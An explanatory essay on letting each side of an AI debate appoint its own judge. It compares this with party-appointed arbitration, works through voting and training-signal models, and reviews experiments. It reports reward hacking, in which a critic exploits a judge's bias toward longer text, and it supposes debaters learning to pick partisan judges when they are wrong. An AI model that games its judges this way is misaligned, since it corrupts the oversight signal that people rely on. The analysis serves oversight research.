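# Should Each Side of an AI Debate Choose Its Own Judge?

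## AI debate and tribunals chosen by the parties

AI debate is a method of overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check unaided. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors.

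In party-appointed arbitration, a much older way of settling disputes than AI debate, two parties who want to stay out of court each name one arbitrator. A third arbitrator chairs the panel, and the three decide the case by majority. The same rule in AI debate would let each side choose one judge on a panel of three. Whether that would make verdicts more accurate depends partly on how similar AI debate is to arbitration.

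### How an AI debate works

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person who asks two AI systems where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The person could not have said whether Alaska was the best choice, but can compare it with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, or when the turns run out. The person, acting as judge, then names a winner. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case.

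The person can act on the verdict and book Bali. The verdict can also serve as a training reward, which is the use Irving and colleagues mainly had in mind. A developer runs many debates, rewards the winner of each, and adjusts the model so that the winning behaviour becomes more likely. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training of this kind at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both wrote solutions and criticised them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and stayed unchanged throughout training. The researchers sampled the judge eight times per debate and split the reward in proportion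 to its votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising during training against the same judge while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. The increase closed about 45 percent of the gap to a model trained on the true answers.

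The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length, so the researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. A flawed judge therefore does more damage in training than in a single decision, because a consistent bias teaches the debaters to exploit it. A rule that lets debaters choose their judges has to account for this.

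Debate is designed for judges weaker than the debaters. A judge who could find the answer alone would not need the debaters, and once AI systems outdo people in some field, weaker judges are the only ones available. Kenton and colleagues chose a smaller model as judge because a laboratory training a new model would naturally use the previous generation to grade it. The hope is that judging a debate is easier than winning one. A novice at the board game Go cannot find the best move, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Irving and colleagues state the underlying claim as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" and treat it as something to test.

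"AI safety via debate" draws a formal analogy in which the judge is a function H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If one agent may hand H a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If a second agent may answer with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With enough alternating turns, H can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody expects real models to get that far. But the argument assumes that H is the same for both players and that the designer of the game picks it, which matters for party appointment.

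Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge could question the consultant. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training from human feedback, where a rater sees one model's output and no argument against it. The consultant has an even chance of defending the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time.

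In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy on questions about unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life and exascale computing. Human judges went from 41.3 percent correct before a debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a consultant, they went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to be meaningful. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge can evidently be too weak to benefit from the arguments, and a panel of three such judges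 would not obviously do better.

### The three-member tribunal

*Is Three a Crowd?* (McLean and Wilson, 2008) describes the usual form of arbitration by three. Each party names one arbitrator, and the two appointees then choose a third, called the chair, the umpire or the neutral. If they cannot agree, an arbitration institution or a court chooses. In some cases the parties pick the chair themselves. The three hear the evidence and arguments, deliberate in private, and decide by majority.

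In most countries, a party to an arbitration may appoint anyone without an improper conflict of interest, including people who are not lawyers and have never arbitrated before (Rogers, 2023, *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*). Arbitral institutions appoint arbitrators in only about a quarter of cases, mostly because a party has failed to act or the two sides cannot agree.

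The modern practice goes back to the Jay Treaty of 1794, under which the United States and Great Britain sent claims left over from the War of Independence to arbitrators they chose. They did so again in 1871 for the *Alabama* claims, in which the United States accused Britain of breaking its neutrality in the American Civil War by supplying warships, including the CSS *Alabama*, to the Confederacy. Each country appointed only one of the tribunal's five members, and the tribunal ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold. The arbitrator V. V. Veeder, whom Rogers quotes, thought that without the right to appoint there would have been no treaty and no award. States were giving up some of their sovereign power to decide, and having a say in the tribunal made that easier to accept.

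The custom of letting each side choose an arbitrator spread from treaties between states to the Hague Convention of 1899, which set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and later to the 1965 convention under which foreign investors bring claims against governments. It also spread to commercial arbitration, where the rules of nearly all the major institutions now allow it.

Party appointment was originally meant to prevent bias. Parties go to international arbitration largely to avoid their opponent's home courts. Letting each side appoint someone of its own nationality, or with some other background that mattered to it, kept any single nation or legal culture from dominating the tribunal or being absent from it. Rogers calls it ironic that the practice is now accused of introducing bias. The critics she discusses include the arbitrator Jan Paulsson, who sees a "moral hazard" in letting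 a party choose one of its judges.

Arbitration in the United States was once more openly partisan. In *Astoria Medical Group* (1962), New York's highest court reasoned that the right to name an arbitrator would be worth little if it covered only neutral people, because parties bargain for it to get someone sympathetic. A 1977 code of ethics from the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association presumed that party-appointed arbitrators in commercial cases were not neutral. It let them discuss the case privately with the party that had named them, provided the other side knew they would do so. McLean and Wilson describe how scholars, institutions and some courts attacked these rules until the presumption was reversed. Appointed arbitrators are now presumed neutral unless the parties agree otherwise, and private talks with them are prohibited. Anyone borrowing the design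 for AI debate therefore has to specify whether an appointed judge is openly partisan, as under the 1977 code, or neutral but familiar with one party's background.

### The same design with AI judges

In an AI debate, each side would name a judge before the arguments start. The debater might choose the judge itself, as a move in the game, or the person or organisation behind it might choose. For example, a developer and an outside auditor who disagree about whether a system is safe to release might each name a judge. The two appointees and a chair would read the same transcript, confer where the debaters cannot see them, and vote.

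A side could appoint a model from the same developer or lineage as its own, hoping that the judge will find a familiar style of argument convincing. If that works, it is a selection effect, because the side chose a judge that already leaned its way. A side could also instruct any capable model to protect the side's case, which would give the model the same role as the 1977 arbitrator. Or it could appoint a person, who may bring expertise or sympathy. A human appointee will normally know who appointed them, and that may be enough to sway their vote even if they had no prior leaning. This is an affiliation effect. An AI judge can show it only if something in its input reveals who appointed it, and whoever runs the panel can leave that out, so blind appointment should be far easier with models than with people.

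Party appointment also combines three decisions that could be made separately for an AI panel: who names the judges, whether the appointed judges vote, and who picks the chair.

In AI debate so far, experimenters have chosen the judges, and some have taken care to keep judges separate from debaters. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) excluded as judges all seven models being tested, as well as GPT-4, which had helped to build the benchmark. A side allowed to appoint its own judge might well consider those models first. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tested candidate judges on six sample debates and settled on a jury of six, made up of two copies each of three models. Some candidates had consistently favoured the proposition or the opposition. An experimenter would reject such a model, but a party would want one that favoured its side.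 For prejudiced human judges, Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote among several judges drawn at random, which gives neither side a say in the selection.

Each side could appoint a judge who joins the panel's deliberation but does not vote. If appointed judges always back their own sides, their votes cancel and the chair decides alone. The appointees can then affect the verdict only by arguing their sides' cases to the chair, which does not require a vote.

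One condition in the experiment by Carro and colleagues resembled a tribunal with partisan members. After reading a debate, a human judge deliberated with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned to argue for one of the two answers in three short turns. The accuracy of the human's final answer was 54.3 percent after the debate and 57.1 percent after the deliberation, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is weak evidence about the effect of partisan colleagues and no evidence about the right to choose them, since the experimenters picked both models and assigned their sides.

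The two appointees, the sides, or an outside body can choose the chair. This choice matters a great deal whenever the appointees disagree. A designer could have an outside body appoint the chair and let each side name a nonvoting adviser, which would keep the representation that the parties value and remove the partisan votes that critics object to.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested party appointment in AI debate by letting each side name a judge and comparing the panel's accuracy with that of a panel chosen another way. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from human arbitrators chosen by the parties and from AI judges chosen by other means.

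Applying findings from arbitration to AI debate is risky, partly because both debaters in most AI debates are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues recommend this, since a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Carro and colleagues and the DeepMind team both did it. The copies share a developer and a model family, and presumably an outlook. If each named a judge from that family, the panel could end up more uniform than one chosen by an outsider, which is the opposite of what the treaty-makers wanted.

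Sides in a debate are also often arbitrary. A state or a company comes to arbitration with an interest that existed before the case and will outlast it, while a debater may be assigned its answer by a coin toss. Some experiments give debaters more choice. In the turn-by-turn format of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), earlier work by Carro's group, one debater chose its position and the other had to take the opposite one. In the original proposal, both debaters choose what to argue and may choose the same answer, a freedom that Irving and colleagues contrast with legal argument. When the debaters agree, there are no opposing sides to represent.

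Human arbitrators may hope that a satisfied party will hire them again, but AI judges earn no fees and have no such incentive. Training could still create a similar problem. If debaters choose their judges and are then rewarded based on the verdict, training will reinforce whichever choices win. A critic like the one in the early DeepMind runs would learn to choose a judge that favors long critiques, even if that judge had nothing to gain.

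Much of the defence of party appointment rests on consent. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79 percent of respondents said that appointing an arbitrator gives a party greater confidence in the process. Defenders add that arbitration needs this confidence because it relies on losers to comply voluntarily. Companies and regulators can refuse to take part in a debate or to accept its result, which two copies of a model in a training run cannot do. The party-appointed tribunal is therefore a much better guide to debates between organisations, each with its own model and its own reasons to distrust a judge the other has picked, than to a single laboratory training a model against itself.

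## How two partisan votes change a panel's verdict

If two organisations each name a judge for an AI debate, each will prefer someone likely to vote for it. If both succeed, the two votes cancel and the chair decides. This may make the panel less accurate, and the loss can be calculated using elementary probability.

### The chance of a correct majority

Suppose one of the two answers is right and the panel decides by majority. An appointed judge votes for its own side with probability b, regardless of the merits. Otherwise it judges independently and is right with probability p. The chair is right with probability c. The probability b includes both selection and affiliation effects.

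The right side's appointee votes correctly with probability

a = b + (1 − b)p,

since its partisan votes happen to be correct. Every partisan vote by the other appointee is wrong, so that judge votes correctly with probability

w = (1 − b)p.

The panel reaches the right verdict if both appointees are correct, or if exactly one of them is and the chair is correct too:

P = aw + c[a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w].

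This treats the three judges' mistakes as unrelated. Correlated errors, which are common among AI judges, would make the extra votes worth less. With p and c both at 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| Partisanship b | Right side's appointee correct (a) | Wrong side's appointee correct (w) | Panel correct (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.747 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.350 | 0.721 |
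| 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.175 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.700 |

A panel of three impartial judges is right 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the chair alone. Fully partisan appointees remove all of that advantage, and the loss is steepest at low levels of partisanship. When appointees are partisan only a quarter of the time, the panel already loses 44 percent of its advantage.

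This is because the advantage survives only when both appointees vote on the merits, which has probability (1 − b)². If only the wrong side's judge is partisan, the other appointee and the chair must both be right, so P = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If only the right side's judge is partisan, the panel errs only when both of the others err, so P = 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Someone who does not know which side is right can expect the average of the two, 0.70, which is the same as for the chair alone.

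### Why each side names a partisan

The table below uses the same figures to show what a side can gain by its choice of judge. "Impartial" means b = 0 and "partisan" means b = 1. The last column gives a side's chance of winning if it is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Own judge | Opponent's judge | Wins if right | Wins if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
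| Partisan | Impartial | 0.910 | 0.510 | 0.71 |
| Impartial | Partisan | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.29 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.50 |

A side does better with a partisan judge, whatever its opponent does and whether or not its own answer is right. The arbitrator Fernandez-Armesto (2012), in *Salient Issues of International Arbitration*, compared the appointment of arbitrators to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. As Rogers summarises his argument, both parties could choose impartial arbitrators, but neither wants to risk the other choosing a more partisan one.

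The comparison is exact only if the sides also care about getting the right verdict. If they care only about winning, each side has the same 0.50 chance of winning with two partisans as with two impartial judges. The people who rely on the verdict are worse off with partisans, because accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.70. This is the situation when the sides are two copies of a model in a training run, since the truth affects each copy only through its reward.

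Suppose a developer and an auditor are debating whether a system is safe, and each values a correct verdict v times as much as a win. Two impartial judges are worth 0.50 + 0.784v to each side, and two partisans are worth 0.50 + 0.70v. If one side names a partisan while the other names an impartial judge, the first side gets 0.71 + 0.70v, which is more than it would get from two impartial judges when v is below 2.5. Above that value, both sides can settle on impartial judges if each trusts the other to do so. But a side that expects a partisan opponent should still name a partisan, however much it cares about the truth.

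According to Rogers, defenders of party appointment reply that open partisanship corrects itself, because a partisan arbitrator alienates the rest of the tribunal, loses influence over the outcome, and becomes less attractive for future appointments, especially as chair. She mentions anecdotes of tribunal members physically leaning away from such a colleague during hearings.

Lost influence is a weak deterrent, however, because the partisan still has a vote. Even if the chair responds to a partisan appointee by voting against that side in every case, the side wins whenever the other appointee votes for it. If that appointee remains impartial, this happens half the time on average, which is as often as the side would win with three impartial judges. The deterrent works only if the partisanship also turns the other appointee against the side, or if a damaged reputation matters later. AI judges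 do not seek future appointments, so whoever runs the panel would have to record their conduct and exclude the worst.

Penalties for naming a partisan judge can also backfire, because a partisan helps the side with the wrong answer more. When the opponent names an impartial judge, a partisan raises the wrong side's chance of winning by 0.294 and the right side's by only 0.126. Suppose the penalty equals a quarter of a win and both sides know who is right. The wrong side still gains by naming a partisan, but the right side would lose by it, since its partisan would add only 0.21 even if the opponent had also named one. The wrong side therefore names the only partisan, and the panel's accuracy is 0.49, compared with 0.70 if there were no penalty. A penalty must exceed 0.294 of a win to deter both sides.

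### Weak appointees and a strong chair

Partisan votes can make a panel more accurate. Suppose the chair is right 80 percent of the time and each appointee, when judging on the merits, is right 60 percent of the time. With impartial appointees, the panel is right 74.4 percent of the time. If the appointees always vote for the side that chose them, their votes cancel and the chair decides, so the panel is right 80 percent of the time.

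The appointees can change the outcome only by agreeing with each other against the chair, so their agreement has to be better evidence than the chair's opinion. A judge with accuracy 0.6 gives odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the answer it chooses, and two such judges who agree independently give odds of 9 to 4. A chair with accuracy 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, so overruling it is usually a mistake. In general, impartial appointees improve on the chair only if

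(p / (1 − p))² > c / (1 − c).

Appointees with an accuracy of 0.6 help a chair whose accuracy is below about 0.69. At 0.7, they help any chair below about 0.845.

Partial partisanship can be worse than either extreme here. The panel is right 73.6 percent of the time at b = 0.5, and its accuracy is lowest, at about 73.1 percent, when b is near 0.3. When one appointee votes for its side and the other, a weak judge, votes on the merits, the panel is right only 70 percent of the time on average. A rule that makes weak appointees somewhat less partisan could therefore lower accuracy.

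A chair sitting alone would also be right 80 percent of the time, so these results don't favor partisan votes. They are a reason not to give weak judges a vote when a much better judge is available. The formula leaves out deliberation, where appointees might still help such a chair by arguing.

### When accuracy depends on effort

The formula also treats p and c as fixed, although a judge's accuracy may depend on how hard it works. Economists have modelled this for panels of three, with party-appointed arbitration as their main example. In the model, the two sides are equally likely to be right. Each member chooses an amount of effort e, which lowers that member's own utility by e²/2. Together, their efforts produce one piece of evidence that all three see. It points to the right side with probability q. They then decide by majority vote.

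In the model, every member of a neutral panel wants the right side to win, while a polarised panel has one neutral member and two partisans for opposite sides. The partisans don't investigate, since no evidence would change their votes. The neutral member investigates alone and casts the deciding vote.

Whether this is a loss depends on how the members' efforts combine. In a dispute over a construction project, one arbitrator might study the engineering and another the financing, and each would understand more because of the other's work. Economists call such efforts strategic complements, and in these cases the neutral panel always has better evidence. If the case depends on one narrow point of labour law, the members would duplicate each other's research. Their efforts are then strategic substitutes, and each neutral member is tempted to leave the work to the others. When the duplication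 is severe enough, the polarised panel does better, because its one working member knows nobody else will do the research.

A worked version of the model uses

q = 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/10 + s(e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃),

where s is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The polarised panel's evidence is right with probability 0.51 whatever the value of s. For the neutral panel, the figure is 0.631 at s = 0.3, 0.53 at s = 0 and 0.507 at s = −0.9. The polarised panel moves ahead once s falls below about −0.59, but within the range the model allows its lead never exceeds about a third of a percentage point. The neutral panel's lead can be many times larger.

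The result is similar if the partisans also value a correct verdict. Those who value it enough do some work, though less than a neutral member would. Polarised panels still do better only when duplication is severe.

For an AI judge, effort is roughly the amount of computation it spends on a case. A designer can fix that amount for every judge, which removes free-riding and therefore the polarised panel's only advantage. Idle partisans are harder to prevent, because a judge instructed to protect its side does not need to check the arguments before it votes, even with a large computing budget. The theoretical model also leaves out the advocates, who supply much of the evidence in an AI debate, so it probably overstates how much a verdict depends on the judges' own research.

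### Scores instead of votes

AI judges often give scores rather than votes, so the panel needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the judges rate one side's answer from 0 to 100. That side's appointee gives 100, the chair 60, and the opponent's appointee 0. The median, or middle score, is the chair's 60, while the mean is 53.3.

If one appointee always gives 0 and the other always gives 100, the mean equals 33.3 plus a third of the chair's score. It is above 50 whenever the chair's score is, so the same side wins whether the panel uses the mean or the median. But the mean can only range from 33.3 to 66.7, which matters if the score is used as a reward or a measure of confidence. The mean also gives appointees a reason to exaggerate. If the chair's 60 is the middle score, an appointee who raises a score from 90 to 100 lifts the mean by 3.3 points but does not change the median.

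*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) analyses this problem for panels of AI judges, but for judges that are faulty rather than partisan. A judge might, for example, give top marks to everything, or have its scores recorded as zeros because the scoring software could not read its output. The smallest judge in the study produced unreadable output on a third of the items in one benchmark.

A single corrupted judge can provably shift the panel's mean score without limit, however large the panel. If one of N judges fails with probability α and its average score when failing is m instead of the true score y, the panel's expected mean moves by α(m − y)/N. Adding judges shrinks the shift, but a corrupted score proportionally further from the true score restores it. This holds only if scores have no upper or lower bound. On a scale of 0 to 100, with out-of-range scores rejected, one judge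 on a panel of three can move the mean by at most 33.3 points, which is still enough to reverse many verdicts.

Their remedy replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. It tolerates corruption of fewer than half the judges. In a panel of three, one corrupted judge can push the median up only as far as the higher of the other two scores. The researchers tested the method with 13 AI judges on three benchmarks, corrupting up to half of the scores. When one form of corruption affected 30 percent of scores, three small judges combined by the geometric median had an error 1.31 times smaller than that of a single model with 18 times their combined parameters. When the judges were imprecise but their errors were centred on the truth, the mean worked better.

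Party appointment can produce two corrupted judges out of three, which is more than the guarantee allows. If the two are biased in opposite directions, the median is still the chair's score, because one appointee scores above it and the other below. If both favour the same side, the scores might be 100, 100 and 60, and the median is 100 whatever the chair thinks. Acharya and colleagues likewise note that when two of three judges are corrupted, errors still average out if they are symmetrical but not if they are biased.

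A panel chosen by the sides therefore needs its partisan judges to favour opposite sides, and a better formula for combining scores cannot replace that opposition. Rival organisations will probably choose such judges, but two copies of one model might not. If both copies chose judges that favour long answers, the side that wrote more would receive two inflated scores.

### Verdicts as a training reward

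Suppose a debater is trained on the panel's verdicts, receiving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It wins with probability P when its answer is right and 1 − P when its answer is wrong, so the training signal, its average gain from being right, is 2P − 1. In the first example, the signal is 0.568 with three impartial judges and 0.40 with two partisans and a chair. If only the wrong side has a partisan, the signal is −0.02, so the debater does slightly better by being wrong.

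*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies what such errors do to a common training method, in which a language model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The paper measures the reward's reliability by J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. When the judge has the same probability P of being correct on right and wrong answers, J equals 2P − 1.

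In their theory, the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and errors in the reward only slow the process. If it is zero, the model makes no systematic progress. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers trained a small model to write Python programs while corrupting its reward by varying amounts, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the theory predicted.

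Two partisan appointees would therefore slow training rather than ruin it, at least if errors were random. A panel with a signal of 0.40 would need about 1.6 times as many steps as one with 0.568 to reduce wrong answers to the same level, according to the theory's formula for the late stage of training.

A partisan who always favours the same role does no more harm than this. Suppose one debater proposes solutions, the other criticises them, and only the proposer has a partisan judge. The panel then accepts 91 percent of right solutions and 51 percent of wrong ones, so J is still 0.40. Training rewards wrong answers over right ones only if partisan judges side with whichever debater is wrong in each case. A debater that knows when it is wrong could cause this by naming a partisan only in those cases, where it gains the most from doing so.

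An acceptable average can also hide failures on particular tasks. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that a weak but informative reward will not make wrong answers more common, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) confirmed this for automatic program tests that were too lenient. But nearly half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks. A panel could likewise be reliable overall but wrong on topics where one side can easily find a sympathetic judge.

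*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies how good the signal from a real AI debate is when there is a single judge whom neither side chose. A proposer answered a question and argued for its answer. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the consultant defends its own answer rather than an assigned one. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

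The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
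| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could have been due to chance. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts.

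Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, and in 16 to 31 percent of those with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers measured only the quality of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

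Debate raised J by roughly 0.07 to 0.10 in the successful pairs, because wrong approvals fell and wrong rejections hardly changed. In the worked example, replacing two impartial appointees with two partisans lowers J by 0.168. The example's accuracies are invented, so the comparison is rough, but partisan appointments could plausibly remove more signal than debate adds. A side with a wrong answer would also have reason to appoint a judge that does not check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing before deployment whether a judge checks these claims, and a designer could require judges to pass that test before they are appointed.

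Training on verdicts has worked when the debaters could not choose the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could not read, rewarding each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge was right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters' training. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve its accuracy in this way. Because the judge was fixed, a debater could raise its reward only through what it wrote.

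Even then, debaters look for weaknesses in the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to keep training from going wrong, and they think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. They also found that debaters exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but that an extra round of debate made up for this.

A debater with the right to appoint a judge could improve its chances by picking a partisan from a list, which is far easier to learn than solving a hard problem. In the worked example, switching from an impartial judge to a partisan raises a side's average chance of winning by 0.21, whether or not the opponent has done the same. Both debaters could learn to do this together, leaving a panel of two opposed partisans and a chair, or one could learn it sooner and win for reasons unrelated to its answers.

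A developer who wanted to keep party appointment could separate the choice of judge from the reward for winning. A frozen copy of the model could make the appointments, so that training on verdicts never changes how it chooses judges. Or the developer could train the appointing model on questions with known answers and reward it when its appointee votes correctly, even when that vote goes against its side.

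## How far arbitrators favour the party that appointed them

How much accuracy a panel loses depends on how partisan its appointees are (b in the voting model). Nobody can observe b directly in arbitration, because tribunals deliberate in private and usually issue a single joint award. Researchers have instead studied the arbitrators who write dissents, the dissenters' later careers, and arbitrators' answers to hypothetical cases.

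### Dissents in investment cases

Most of this research concerns investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor (the claimant) brings a case against a government (the respondent). In 2009 the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg surveyed about 150 published decisions by three-member investment tribunals. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015) reports that a party-appointed arbitrator had written a separate opinion in 34 of the cases, or 22 percent, and that the losing party had appointed all 34 of these arbitrators. Van den Berg feared that parties had come to expect a "mandatory dissent" from their appointee whenever they lost, and he called for a moratorium on dissents by party appointees.

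If arbitrators did not lean towards the party that appointed them, winners' appointees would dissent about as often as losers' appointees, and the chance of all 34 dissents coming from losers' appointees would be about one in 17 billion. The count is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because van den Berg's category of losing parties includes those that lost only in part. When both sides lost something, a dissent by either appointee would have fitted the pattern. Even so, the link between appointment and dissent is too strong to be an accident.

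Rogers objects that van den Berg counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including concurrences, in which an arbitrator accepts the result but adds a comment or prefers other reasons. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt*, Egypt's appointee wrote two sentences agreeing with the whole award, except that he was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly. Rogers thinks such an opinion can reassure the losing party by showing that its appointee paid attention and still agreed with nearly everything. Van den Berg asks why anyone would write separately on so small a point. The objection favoured Egypt, which would owe less if interest compounded less often.

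Puig (2016), in *Blinding International Justice*, collected a similar set of opinions. According to Rogers, 65 percent of them favoured the appointing party and the other 35 percent (19 of 54) did not clearly favour either party. The 65 percent is well below van den Berg's figure, but every opinion in Puig's set that clearly favoured one party favoured the appointing party.

Rogers also points out that arbitrators rarely dissent. Tribunals were unanimous in 78 percent of van den Berg's cases and in 83 to 84 percent of Puig's. If appointees always voted for their own sides, every case would produce a dissent. Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, add that the dissent rate in investment cases fell to 12 percent in 2010, and that judges dissented in 62 percent of cases at the United States Supreme Court and 25 percent at the Supreme Court of Canada. Van den Berg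 dismisses the comparison with courts because parties do not appoint supreme court judges. He prefers a comparison with commercial arbitration, where he puts the dissent rate at about 8 percent.

Rogers (2014), in *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators*, notes that van den Berg's article also mentions at least seven dissents by arbitrators whom neither party had appointed. Counting them would raise the dissent rate to 27 percent and lower the share written by losers' appointees to 83 percent. But these dissents have no bearing on van den Berg's question, which is about how party appointees behave. He complains that his critics have never explained why a winner's appointee does not dissent.

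Brower and Rosenberg's explanation is that arbitrators often share the outlook of the party that appointed them, which they call "good due diligence by counsel". Van den Berg accepts that a shared outlook may lie behind some dissents but doubts that it could account for all of them. A strong selection effect could, however, produce a very lopsided pattern even if every arbitrator voted sincerely. Brower and Rosenberg are defending the arbitrators' good faith, not the panel's accuracy, and a sincere judge whom a party picked for a known leaning can distort a verdict as much as an insincere one.

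Dissents are also a poor measure of the harm partisanship does, because a dissenter has been outvoted. Suppose that arbitrators who judge on the merits are always right, and that each appointee is partisan in 22 percent of cases. The wrong side's appointee then dissents in 22 percent of cases, and the right side's appointee never dissents. These results match both of van den Berg's figures, even though every verdict is correct.

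When a partisan vote changes the result, the partisan and a mistaken chair form the majority, and the other appointee dissents. That dissenter is right but, like a partisan who fails, was appointed by the losing side. A count of dissents therefore cannot separate partisans who failed from honest arbitrators whom a partisan helped to defeat. A unanimous award doesn't prove that nobody was partisan either. Rogers mentions the view that some appointees accept defeat on the main issue in return for lower damages, interest or costs.

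### An experiment on affiliation

Past cases cannot show whether arbitrators favour a party because it appointed them or whether it appointed them because they already leaned its way. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tried to isolate the effect of being appointed by a party, the affiliation effect, by randomly assigning which party had appointed each arbitrator.

*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a 2016 Wolters Kluwer blog post by one of the experimenters, describes the experiment's design. Working arbitrators read a short account of an imaginary case in which they sat on the tribunal. Some read that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that the appointment was blind, so they did not know who had chosen them. They then decided how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. With 266 participants, the researchers estimated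 that being appointed by a party made an arbitrator about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. Because the appointments were assigned at random, the difference cannot be the result of parties choosing arbitrators who already favoured them.

Susan Franck, a legal scholar who has also run experiments on arbitrators, made two criticisms that Rogers repeats. One is that Puig and Strezhnev failed to allow for a custom in real cases that winning investors reliably recover their costs and winning states do not. Random assignment partly answers this objection, because the custom would influence arbitrators in both groups and so could not by itself create a gap between them. It might still make the gap larger or smaller, depending on which party had won.

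Franck also objects that a survey of thirty to forty minutes is very different from two or three years as a party's appointee on a real case, and this criticism is harder to answer. The effect could be weaker in real cases, because arbitrators study the evidence and have to defend their views to two colleagues, or stronger, because they deal with the party's lawyers for years and may hope for more work.

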